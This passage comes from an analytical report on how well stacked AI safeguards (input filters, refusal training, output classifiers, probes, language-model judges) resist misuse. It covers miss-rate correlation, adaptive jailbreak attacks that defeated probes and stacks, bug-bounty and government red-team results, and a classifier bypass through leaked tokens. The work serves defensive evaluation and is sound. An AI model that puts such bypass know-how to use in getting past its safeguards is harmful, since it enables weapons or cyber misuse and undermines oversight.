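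Exemptions for vetted customers need separate treatment. The exploits that Astra writes for these customers under Daybreak Blue are not misses, because the customers have permission to do the work. But protection against misuse of the exemptions depends largely on vetting and account security, since a criminal who steals an approved customer's credentials also gets the exemption. The number of exempted accounts is therefore a measure of attack surface, and a provider can reduce it by letting approvals expire.

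Old models resemble unsupported software. Astra refused nearly all of the biology prompts that automated attackers had written against earlier models, but anyone who can still use an older model can get around that improvement. Older models are usually less capable, which limits the damage, and retiring them removes that option.

For AI safeguards, the equivalent of patching speed is the time between a report of a bypass and a working fix on every route to the model. When a cloud company resells a model and runs the safeguards itself, a fix protects that company's customers only once it reaches the company's systems. An average time to fix can hide a delay on one route, so the provider should record when the last route received the fix.

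Classifiers, like endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, can either block or only raise alerts. Providers have good reason to have a new classifier only record its results at first, so they can check for false positives. But until it can stop answers, it is not a layer, and a diagram that includes it overstates the protection in place.

### Why AI misuse has no claims data

AI providers' system cards report how models and safeguards perform on test prompts. Their threat reports describe cases of misuse they have found, sometimes with counts of banned accounts or affected users. Neither gives the amount of misuse that providers missed or the losses that misuse caused. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

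Companies file insurance claims because they have a reason to report their losses and a contract that specifies whom to tell. Someone defrauded by a scammer using AI-written messages has no contract with the AI provider and usually can't know which model wrote them. If the victim is a company with cyber insurance, its claim will record the fraud or ransomware but will seldom mention AI. Some losses from AI misuse are therefore probably already in the claims data, unlabeled. For the rarest and worst harms, there may be no past cases to count.

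Even complete records would not allow a study like Marsh's, which compared thousands of companies. Only a handful of providers run the most capable models, and they differ in far more than their safeguards. Useful comparisons would have to be made within one provider, between accounts, routes or periods. Security researchers have mostly lacked the chance to run randomized trials, and none of the 18 studies was one, but an AI provider could switch on a new classifier for a random half of its accounts and send samples from both halves to the same reviewers. This would measure how many prohibited answers the classifier prevents, but not how much harm those answers would have done.

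More public data on harm could be collected. Woods and Seymour note that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches created the records behind many academic studies. One academic's public database of ransomware victims, compiled from press reports, led to several more. A long history isn't necessary, since two of the insurers that produced evidence for their review were less than eight years old. To build similar data on AI misuse, police and insurers might start by recording whether a case involved an AI model and how they know.

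In the meantime, analysts have to estimate the risk in parts. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a method that divides the risk into scenarios, such as one class of attacker going after one kind of target, and estimates how often each attack is attempted, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Tests of a stack of controls can inform the probability of success. They provide very little information about how often people try or how much harm a success does, and an error in either of those estimates changes the result as much as the same proportional error in the miss rate.

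## Estimating what one more layer adds

Before anyone comes to harm, a provider can measure the chance that a prohibited request gets past every layer. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives an estimate of one leaked answer a day for the invented product, but the estimate is accurate only if the layers miss independently. Security researchers have tested this assumption for firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters by running several products against the same attacks and recording which attacks each product missed. In October 2026 a researcher published a similar test of checks on AI agents. The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the defenses, and attackers who do adapt could increase the overlap in what the layers miss.

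### From overlap to leaked answers

Suppose two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and r is their overlap. The share of prohibited requests that gets past both is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the two layers' miss rates multiplied together, and the second is the extra leakage from overlap. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, which is the difference between the rate at which both layers actually miss and the rate that independence predicts, divided by the square root in the second term.

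In the invented product, the input filter and refusal training each miss 10%, so the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With an overlap of 0.43, a typical figure for two language models that judge the same AI agent's actions, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or 4.9%. Of the day's 1,000 prohibited requests, 49 would get past both layers, compared with 10 if there were no overlap. Refusal training still catches 90% of all prohibited requests, but only about half of those the filter missed.

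| Overlap | Requests out of 1,000 that get past both layers | Share of the filter's 100 misses that refusal training catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.43 | 49 | 51% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, and the relative increase is larger for better layers. If each layer missed only 1%, the same overlap would make the joint miss rate 11 times what we would get by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

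When two layers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses can't reach 1. Its maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate and p₂ the larger. If one layer misses 10% and the other 50%, the maximum is 0.33, so a correlation that looks moderate can mean that the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses.

The formula also works only for pairs of layers. If three layers each miss 10% of 1,000 requests, and any two of them both miss 49, the number that gets past all three can be anywhere from 0 to 49, depending on how much the three sets of 49 overlap. Testers have to run the whole stack to find out.

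Two layers can overlap even when separate teams build them from different parts, because some requests are harder to recognize than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are easy and each layer misses 5% of them, while 100 are hard and each layer misses 55%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, about 2 easy requests and 30 hard ones get past both layers, more than three times the 10 expected from multiplying the overall miss rates. The overlap is 0.25. It depends on the mix of requests in the test as well as on the layers, so a figure from one test set may not hold for another.

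### Security products tested on the same attacks

Boggs, Du and Stolfo (2014), in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, studied attacks that infect a computer when it just visits a web page. They took links from a live feed of spam and opened them on deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, recording 1,463 infections over five and a half weeks. For each infection they kept the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the program that the attacker installed. They then gave each of more than 40 security products the kind of data it reads. Many of the emails were slight variations on one another, so they grouped them into 36 clusters. They credited a product with detecting a cluster only if it detected every attack in that cluster.

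Of the 36 clusters, the best antivirus product caught 29 and the best domain-reputation system, which checks web addresses against a list of suspicious ones, caught 22. Together they caught 33 and missed 3. If their misses were independent, they would both be expected to miss 7/36 × 14/36, or 7.6%, of the clusters, which is 2.7. The overlap in their misses is 0.04, but a sample of 36 is too small to estimate it precisely. One more shared miss would have raised it to 0.18, and one fewer would have made it negative.

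Across all pairs of products, the correlation averaged slightly above zero. Some pairs had a negative correlation, so they caught more together than two independent products would. Boggs and colleagues suggest that companies could gain a lot from products that seem redundant. However, their example understates the effect of a small correlation. They imagine products that detect 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2, and expect a combined detection rate of "slightly less than 98%". The formula gives 95.6%, so the pair would miss more than twice as many attacks as two independent products.

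Frei (2013) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, published by the product-testing company NSS Labs. He analyzed tests of 37 products from 24 vendors against as many as 1,711 exploits, which are code or data that take advantage of software flaws. In 91% of the 606 product pairs, the two products missed more exploits together than they would have if their failures were independent, on average 6.1 times as many. Only 19 pairs blocked every exploit. In the 2013 test of nine firewalls, a model that assumed independence predicted that no exploit would get past more than three of them, but eight exploits got past all nine.

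The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The table gives both studies' joint miss rates and the overlap each rate implies. The overlaps for Frei's tests are rough estimates because they come from group averages.

| Pair | Miss rate of each product | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best antivirus and best domain reputation (Boggs and colleagues) | 19% and 39% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 0.04 |
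| Two products that protect individual computers (Frei) | 45% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 0.22 |
| Two intrusion prevention systems (Frei) | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 0.09 |
| Two firewalls, 2013 test (Frei) | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 0.19 |
| Intrusion prevention system and firewall, 2012 tests (Frei) | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.09 |

Both studies found small positive overlaps. The products for individual computers and the 2013 firewalls overlapped by about the same amount, but this raised the joint miss rate by a factor of 1.3 for the computer products and 5.8 for the firewalls, which individually missed far fewer exploits. On the first scan, the products that Boggs and colleagues tested caught an average of only 11.3 of the 36 clusters. When products miss that much, an overlap of 0.2 adds only about 9% to their shared misses. AI layers that miss 10% or less are closer to Frei's firewalls, so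 their designers should expect multiplying the layers' miss rates to understate the joint miss rate considerably.

The two studies offer opposite explanations. Frei attributes vendors' shared gaps to their reliance on the same sources of threat intelligence and vulnerability research. Boggs and colleagues wonder whether overlap was low because vendors share too little. The timing of the tests may reconcile these views. Boggs and colleagues usually scanned new attacks within minutes of their arrival, when each vendor had only its own methods to go on. Frei's exploits were already public, some for years, so vendors had had time to learn from the same sources. In the study by Boggs and colleagues, the average product detected 11.3 clusters at first scan and 27.3 after some weeks, so testing the same products on old attacks would have given very different results.

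Studies of antivirus software provide evidence for both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) explored how much detection improves when several products scan the same malware. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined larger combinations in *Diversity for Security*, using 32 antivirus engines that scanned 1,599 malware samples daily for up to 30 days. Decoy machines had collected the samples in 2008. To avoid overstating the benefit of combining engines, the researchers excluded the six with miss rates above 10%.

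None of the other 26 engines caught every sample on every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs (25%) did, and the worst pair missed less than 1%. The share of combinations that caught everything rose to 52% with three engines, 73% with four and 87% with five.

Yet at least one sample was missed by 14 engines on the same day. If the engines had failed independently, each missing less than 10% of samples, this would almost certainly not have happened anywhere in the data. A second engine removed most of the misses because few samples were hard, but many engines missed the same hard ones. This resembles Frei's eight exploits. The results probably overstate how well antivirus combinations perform, because the service that ran the engines passed every submitted sample to all the vendors. They may also understate it, because the researchers tested only the part of each product that matches files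 against known malware.

### Whether reading different data reduces overlap

If overlap comes from products making the same judgment about the same data, a designer should combine products that read different data. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that direct evidence on the value of such diversity is rare. Neither of the two large product tests settles the question.

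Boggs and colleagues had the right data for a test, but they published only correlations averaged over all pairs of products. Judging by their product list, about three quarters of the possible pairs are two antivirus engines, so we can learn little about the other pairs from the average. Frei left out pairs of one product on the computer and one on the network because the two groups of tests had too few exploits in common. He did pair intrusion prevention systems with firewalls, a different kind of product that also inspects network traffic, but their overlap was no lower than that between two intrusion prevention systems.

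The best hint of what another layer adds comes from the three clusters that both the antivirus product and the domain-reputation system missed. Snort, which inspects network traffic, caught two of them, and SpamAssassin, which examines the email, caught all three. Boggs and colleagues also sent real users 360 copies of the emails with harmless links, ten for each cluster, and nobody clicked on the email from one of the three missed clusters. These results fit the idea that layers using different data miss different attacks. But three clusters is a very small sample, and SpamAssassin had an easy task because every attack in the study arrived as widespread spam.

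### Rules and language-model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides a better test. It examines checks on AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. These checks can stop an agent's action before it takes effect, such as deleting a company's database. This is a different problem from misuse, but the layers' errors are relevant. Yang ran five layers on 1,119 sample actions, 560 of which the layers should have blocked. One was a rule layer, which compares an action's text with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict.

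The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A second judge also missed 10.5%. The two judges together would have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human. The study had no human reviewers, so nobody knows what they would have decided. Yang therefore also reports a stricter count that includes only outright blocks. On that count, the median overlap was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge. The results below use the stricter count unless otherwise noted.

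Yang expresses each result as a number of equivalent layers, which is easier to interpret than a correlation:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The result is how many independent layers, each missing a share g, would leak as much as the real stack. For two 10% layers with a joint miss rate of 1%, it is 2. With the joint miss rate of 4.9% from the earlier example, it is 1.3, so the second layer contributes about a third of what its buyer might expect.

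The measure needs a second number beside it, the floor. This is the value a stack gets when its other layers catch nothing that its best layer misses:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

When all the miss rates are equal, the floor is 1. For one layer that misses 10% and another that misses 50%, it is 1.54, so the pair can score about one and a half layers even when the second adds nothing. An extreme case in Yang's data is a list of 50 blocked patterns that missed 86% of the actions. When the list was paired with a judge, the floor was between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair's score of 1.91 to 1.97 is weaker evidence of near-independence than it appears.

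| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three judges from one vendor | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

If the three layers of the invented product overlapped like the three judges from one vendor, the stack would miss 0.1 to the power of 1.46, or 3.5%, and leak 35 answers a day instead of one. A fourth layer that raised the exponent to 1.65 would reduce this to 22 a day, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates would give one leaked answer every ten days. This calculation illustrates the size of the effect but does not predict it, because the invented layers are not Yang's judges.

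Using judges from different vendors helped little. Pairing a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with one from another vendor was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two judges from a single vendor. The pattern held when Yang collected three judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions, although their individual miss rates changed a lot.

Yang could not establish why the judges overlap. Some actions are probably hard for any language model to judge. Estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest may come from something the models have in common, but Yang warns against assuming so.

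### A better layer that added nothing

One result in Yang's paper shows especially clearly why a layer should not be judged by its own miss rate. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, and the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. Anyone testing the rule layer alone would see a 20% improvement and conclude that the new rules were worth adding. But a stack of three judges plus the improved rule layer let through the same actions as before. All four judges already caught nearly all of the newly caught actions, and every combination of three judges already caught the rest.

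A less accurate layer can add more than a more accurate one. The three judges from one vendor together let through 32 of the 560 actions. The fourth judge, which missed 9.8% on its own, caught 13 of those 32. The rule layer, which missed 13.9% on its own, caught 28.

Text rules may still be a poor safeguard against misuse, because commands tend to have fixed forms that a pattern can match, while people can phrase a request for prohibited help in countless ordinary ways. Even on agent actions, the rule layer did well only in areas that the standard rules addressed. It missed about 6% in two of Yang's three collections and 53% in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas outside those rules. A layer that misses half of the requests lets through about half of what the other layers miss, even if its misses are independent of theirs.

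There are other reasons for caution. Yang wrote the software that contains the rule layer, and all three main collections came from that project. On a set of risky code samples from another team, where every layer missed most of the cases, the rule layer and a judge together scored only about halfway between the floor and independence. Yang found no significant correlation between the rule layer and the judges in the main data, but the sample was too small to show that they are independent. Most importantly, nobody was trying to get past the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and might also find a way to deceive the judge.

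### Choosing a layer by what it adds

*ALDR* (2011), a paper from Columbia University, proposes judging a set of security products by the share of test attacks that at least one product detects. The value of a new product is the increase in that share. An AI provider can measure the value of a new safeguard layer the same way if it records which layers miss each test request.

Ordinary traffic doesn't show how every layer would judge the same request, because once an input filter blocks a request, the later layers never see it. Testers have to run every layer on every test request with blocking switched off. The output classifier is harder to test because it needs an answer to judge, and the model refuses most prohibited requests. A developer that has a version of the model without refusal training can use it to generate the missing answers. Otherwise, it can test the classifier only on requests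 the model answers, which shows what the classifier adds to the existing layers but not how much it overlaps with refusal training.

Suppose testers send 1,000 prohibited requests through the input filter and the model, and 49 get past both. The provider is considering a third layer, which could be either another language model that reads the conversation or a check that uses different evidence, such as the account's history.

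| Candidate | Misses alone, out of 1,000 | Catches among the 49 that got through | Still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language-model classifier | 80 | 20 | 29 |
| Check on account history | 300 | 34 | 15 |

Adding the account check would let through roughly half as many misuse attempts as adding the classifier, even though the account check alone misses 30% of attempts and the classifier alone misses 8%. But the account check might block more legitimate users, which the provider would have to weigh before buying either.

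The numbers are invented, but Yang's results give some reason to start the search with a different mechanism. So does Frei's advice that companies study how specific combinations perform, because the best partner for a product depends on what that product misses. For misuse, an account's history and verified identity are probably the clearest cases of different evidence, since a user can't change them by rewording a request. Signals from inside the model, such as the activations OpenAI monitors, are a less certain case because they come from the same network that decides whether to refuse. OpenAI trains its refusals and classifiers separately, but the results for judges from different vendors show that separate training doesn't guarantee low overlap. In each case, the provider should treat a difference in mechanism as a reason to test a layer, then use the test results to decide whether to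 add it.

Such a test needs many requests. With only 49 leaks, the account check's catch rate of 69% could be anywhere from about 56% to 82%, and the classifier's 41% anywhere from 27% to 55%. These ranges nearly touch, even though the measured rates are 28 percentage points apart. To support a claim that a stack misses no more than 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 prohibited requests with no leaks. The requests must also differ in more than wording. Boggs and colleagues began with 730 distinct emails and ended up with 36 clusters, and a provider that generates thousands of variations on a few dozen prompts has the same problem.

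The provider also has to decide before the test what counts as a catch. If Yang counts a referral to a human as a catch, the fourth judge catches 21 of the 26 actions that then get past the other three. The rule layer catches 22, so its lead almost disappears. The fourth judge referred far more actions to humans than any other layer did. For a classifier that only raises alerts, the stricter count, which excludes referrals, is the right one.

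Finally, the record applies only to the versions tested. When Yang collected verdicts from one judge, in 50 of 112 batches the vendor served a different model from the one requested, and in 36 of these the switch was visible only in the log of model names. Bishop and colleagues likewise report that some antivirus engines stopped detecting malware they had caught earlier. A provider should therefore log the version of every layer and repeat the test when any of them changes, using new requests as well as old ones, because the layers may have adapted to the old ones.

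## Testing the whole stack against attackers who adapt

The attacks in the studies of firewalls, antivirus engines and agent checks did not adapt to the defenses, but a person who misuses an AI product can reword a refused request until one version gets through. If an output classifier misses 10% of a test set, the attacker only has to find requests like those 10%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much less a safeguard can block when an attack adapts. One layer, a filter that blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, stopped all 100 requests in a fixed attack and none of the 100 in an adaptive one. Another layer, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain wording and none of the versions the adaptive attack produced.

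Whole stacks can fail in the same way. In *STACK*, a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested an open model protected by an input filter and an output classifier. The stack let through 0% of extremely dangerous requests under standard attacks and 71% under an attack aimed at that stack.

### Three questions a test can answer

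Suppose someone wants code to exploit a flaw in a bank's servers. One wording of the request might get past only the input filter, and another past only the output classifier. Both layers then fail against the same aim, but neither request gets through the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that testers often confuse.

| Question | What the testers do | What the answer is good for |
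|---|---|---|
| Are the same harmful aims reachable past each layer? | Attack each layer separately, with requests written to beat that layer | Finding aims that no layer protects against |
| Do two layers fail on the same request? | Send identical requests to both layers | Measuring overlap |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Attack all the layers together, as users would meet them | Estimating what an attacker can obtain |

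The formula that converts overlap into a joint miss rate applies only when every layer is tested on the same requests, so it can't use results from separate attacks on each layer, which are the easiest to collect. Neither kind of test gives the leak rate of the assembled stack, because an attacker there has to get a single request past every layer, and some layers change what the later ones receive.

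### Seven layers around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed answered all three questions for the same seven layers, placed around Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, two small open models from 2023. The main results are for Vicuna, which is worse at refusing. For each layer, they ran an automated attack three times on 100 harmful aims from a public benchmark, giving 300 attempts per result. The attack used information about which layer it faced to revise its requests. An automatic grader classified each answer as harmful or not.

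They then repeated the experiment with a different kind of automated attack and a median of 24 tries per aim instead of 720.

| Layer around Vicuna | Success of the large attack | Success of the small attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard classifier: a separate language model that judges request and answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Vote: the model answers several altered copies of the request, and the majority decides | 0.65 | 0.19 |
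| Filter for improbable text | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Probe in the middle of the network | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Statistical check for odd-looking text | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Probe early in the network | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Standing instruction that primes the model to refuse | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Against the large attack, the guard classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. The vote helped a little, and the other five layers left the success rate within the margin of error for an unprotected model, 0.69 to 0.79. The grader made mistakes, but they did not change this result. When a human reader relabeled 618 answers, mostly ones the grader had found difficult, attack success rose by no more than 0.06 for any layer.

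The small attack reversed the ranking. It succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, over six times as often as the large attack had, with a thirtieth of the tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The standing instruction, which had been useless against the large attack, was the best layer against the small one. A designer who had tested with only the large attack would have kept the guard and dropped the instruction.

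### Noise and difficulty

The researchers recorded which of the 100 aims the attack achieved against each layer and correlated the results. Correlations between pairs of layers, excluding the guard, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these numbers appear to prove that the layers share blind spots.

The noise control repeated the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards. The aims achieved in one run correlated with those achieved in another at 0.62 on average. These runs had no layers, so the correlation came only from the aims, the attack and the grading. The correlation between two layers' failures has to exceed this baseline before their shared failures can be attributed to the layers. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.026 at most, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 average differed by up to 0.094. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore found no sign that any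 two layers failed together more than two runs of the same attack do. The layers may still be dependent, but the experiment can't show which of them are near-duplicates.

Most of the remaining correlation came from the difficulty of the aims, which can make even unrelated layers appear to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the attack achieved each aim with no safeguards. Controlling for it reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, which is a larger reduction than Yang estimated for judges of agent actions. On Llama 2 the reduction was only 34%, so the share of correlation explained by difficulty depends on the model as well as the test set.

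Every layer received the same 800 requests, and two of the layers blocked none of them. Both passed along the model's own answers, so their failures were identical to each other's and to those of the model without safeguards. This gave the two layers an overlap of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they use the same flawed method. The real cause was visible only by comparison with the unprotected runs.

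A layer that blocks many requests can also add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 requests, but most of those would have failed anyway. The pattern of successful attacks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.965 to the pattern for the unprotected model.

### The assembled stack

All seven layers together let through 2% of the large attack's attempts on Vicuna, and the guard alone let through 3%. The difference is too small to measure, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard and attacked the other six layers as one stack. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of those six layers alone.

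Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the same 47% of the attack's aims succeeded against every one of the six layers when each was tested separately. The stack should therefore have improved on its best layer by about 17 percentage points, but it improved by 7. They also tested four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

They attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but part of it is probably chance. An attack doesn't achieve the same aims every time, and the prediction counted an aim as achieved only if six separate attacks all succeeded. The two probes show the effect clearly, because neither blocked any of the large attack's final requests. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of the aims, with a correlation of 0.62, will both succeed on about 67%. The prediction from separate tests of the probes was also 67%, but the assembled pair let through 75%, so the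 extra protection in the prediction came from chance.

Multiplying the success rates would have been worse, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals. Six layers that did nothing would each have a success rate of 0.74, and multiplying those rates would give 0.16 when the true combined rate was still 0.74. A provider can avoid this error by using the share of otherwise successful attacks that each layer lets through.

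Testing the layers separately also underestimated how often the stack would refuse legitimate users. The researchers sent 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Sixty were refused by at least one of the seven layers tested alone, and the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Some layers change what the model reads or how it answers, and together these changes produced the additional refusals. On 400 harmless requests from another benchmark, the refusal rate predicted from the separate tests was 90%, and the measured rate was 99.5%.

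These rates are far higher than a commercial product would have, partly because both sets consist of requests that look suspicious. With no added layers, Vicuna refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable layers to block 1% of ordinary instructions, yet the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless look-alikes. So a threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may block a very different share of harmless requests on another.

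### What weak models can and can't show

Testers can estimate a correlation between failures only if there are enough failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna for this reason, and the same requirement is the main limit on their results. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the large attack succeeded only 15% of the time without safeguards, and the three estimates of the noise control were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, no pair of layers exceeded the control, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna results, but the third run overturned that conclusion.

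The full stack around Llama 2 let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 300 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. The six layers without the guard gave a more useful result, letting through 6.3% of attempts when the prediction was 1.3%. The best single layer let through 5.3%, so again the stack did no better than its best layer.

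The experiment used small models, single requests and two automated attacks, and it had no account-level enforcement. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would get past the layers around GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model. The errors it exposed in the usual methods are more likely to carry over, because they come from how testers combine results and don't depend on model size.

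### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public results for a commercial stack come from Anthropic, which tests its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output classifier trained on artificial examples, which a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that bypass the safeguards on most of the prohibited questions in a field. Like OpenAI, Anthropic assumes that a weapon builder without expertise would need many answers.

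Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype safeguard achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

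One reported attack appeared to succeed until Anthropic found that the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the output classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, and the fault was in the software around it, which only a test of the assembled product could have revealed.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the participants' requests against different versions of the system:

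| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and an input filter | 2% |
| With refusal training, an input filter and an output classifier | 0.5% |

In the last row, 99.5% of attacks failed, but 84% also failed against the model with no safeguards, so the safeguards can't be credited with all of those failures. Sharma and colleagues think that many participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. The safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by a factor of about 32, and nearly all of that reduction came from the classifiers.

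An improved version increased refusals and running costs far less. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a statistically insignificant increase, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Those prompts were a fixed set, and human attackers did better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a February 2025 test in which the public was invited to attack a version that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight questions, and in the last two days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers than real misuse would be, because an automatic grader told them whether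 an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

### Cheaper classifiers and a thinner margin

After further attacks on the older system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input filter with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage, as OpenAI does, and ran the exchange classifier only on suspicious conversations. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the two then decide jointly.

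Paid testers attacked each system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a finding as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Added compute, relative to the older system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
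| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few findings. If the final system had been as weak as the older one, testers would have expected 3.7 high-risk findings in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the payments and the model behind the classifiers also changed between some of the tests.

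Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The older system in the table refused 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the paid program also found none for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours without success therefore depends on the testers as much as on the stack.

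Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers, and worked better in combination. This gives some support for including signals from inside the model in a stack. But this result came from replaying about 7,000 earlier attacks, and the probes in the Saudi study failed completely once an attack adapted to them. The final system's results against human attackers are better evidence, since the system they attacked included the probe.

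A successful bypass may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two known bypasses on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A test that records only whether the model answered will miss this loss. But the large difference between the two bypasses suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

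### Official and independent tests of deployed stacks

AISI often reports how long its testers need to get past a product's safeguards. The time to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2026, AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports.

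Such times differ greatly by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker puts the time to break one model at about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms, because companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous fields. A single figure for a whole product would hide this difference. The times measure how long it takes to find a bypass, and once someone has published it, the next person may need only minutes.

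Official testers can have much more access than an attacker. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could examine parts of the stack separately. This access is close to what a full comparison of layers requires, and outsiders can't make that comparison without the provider's help.

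AISI does not get this access for every model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic told the institute that no organization outside the United States had access to it. ITPro also cites reports that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this.

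FAR.AI compares products by what it costs to break their safeguards reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes its July 2026 tests, in which the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Because all four faced identical conditions, these results allow a more informative comparison than figures from each developer's own tests.

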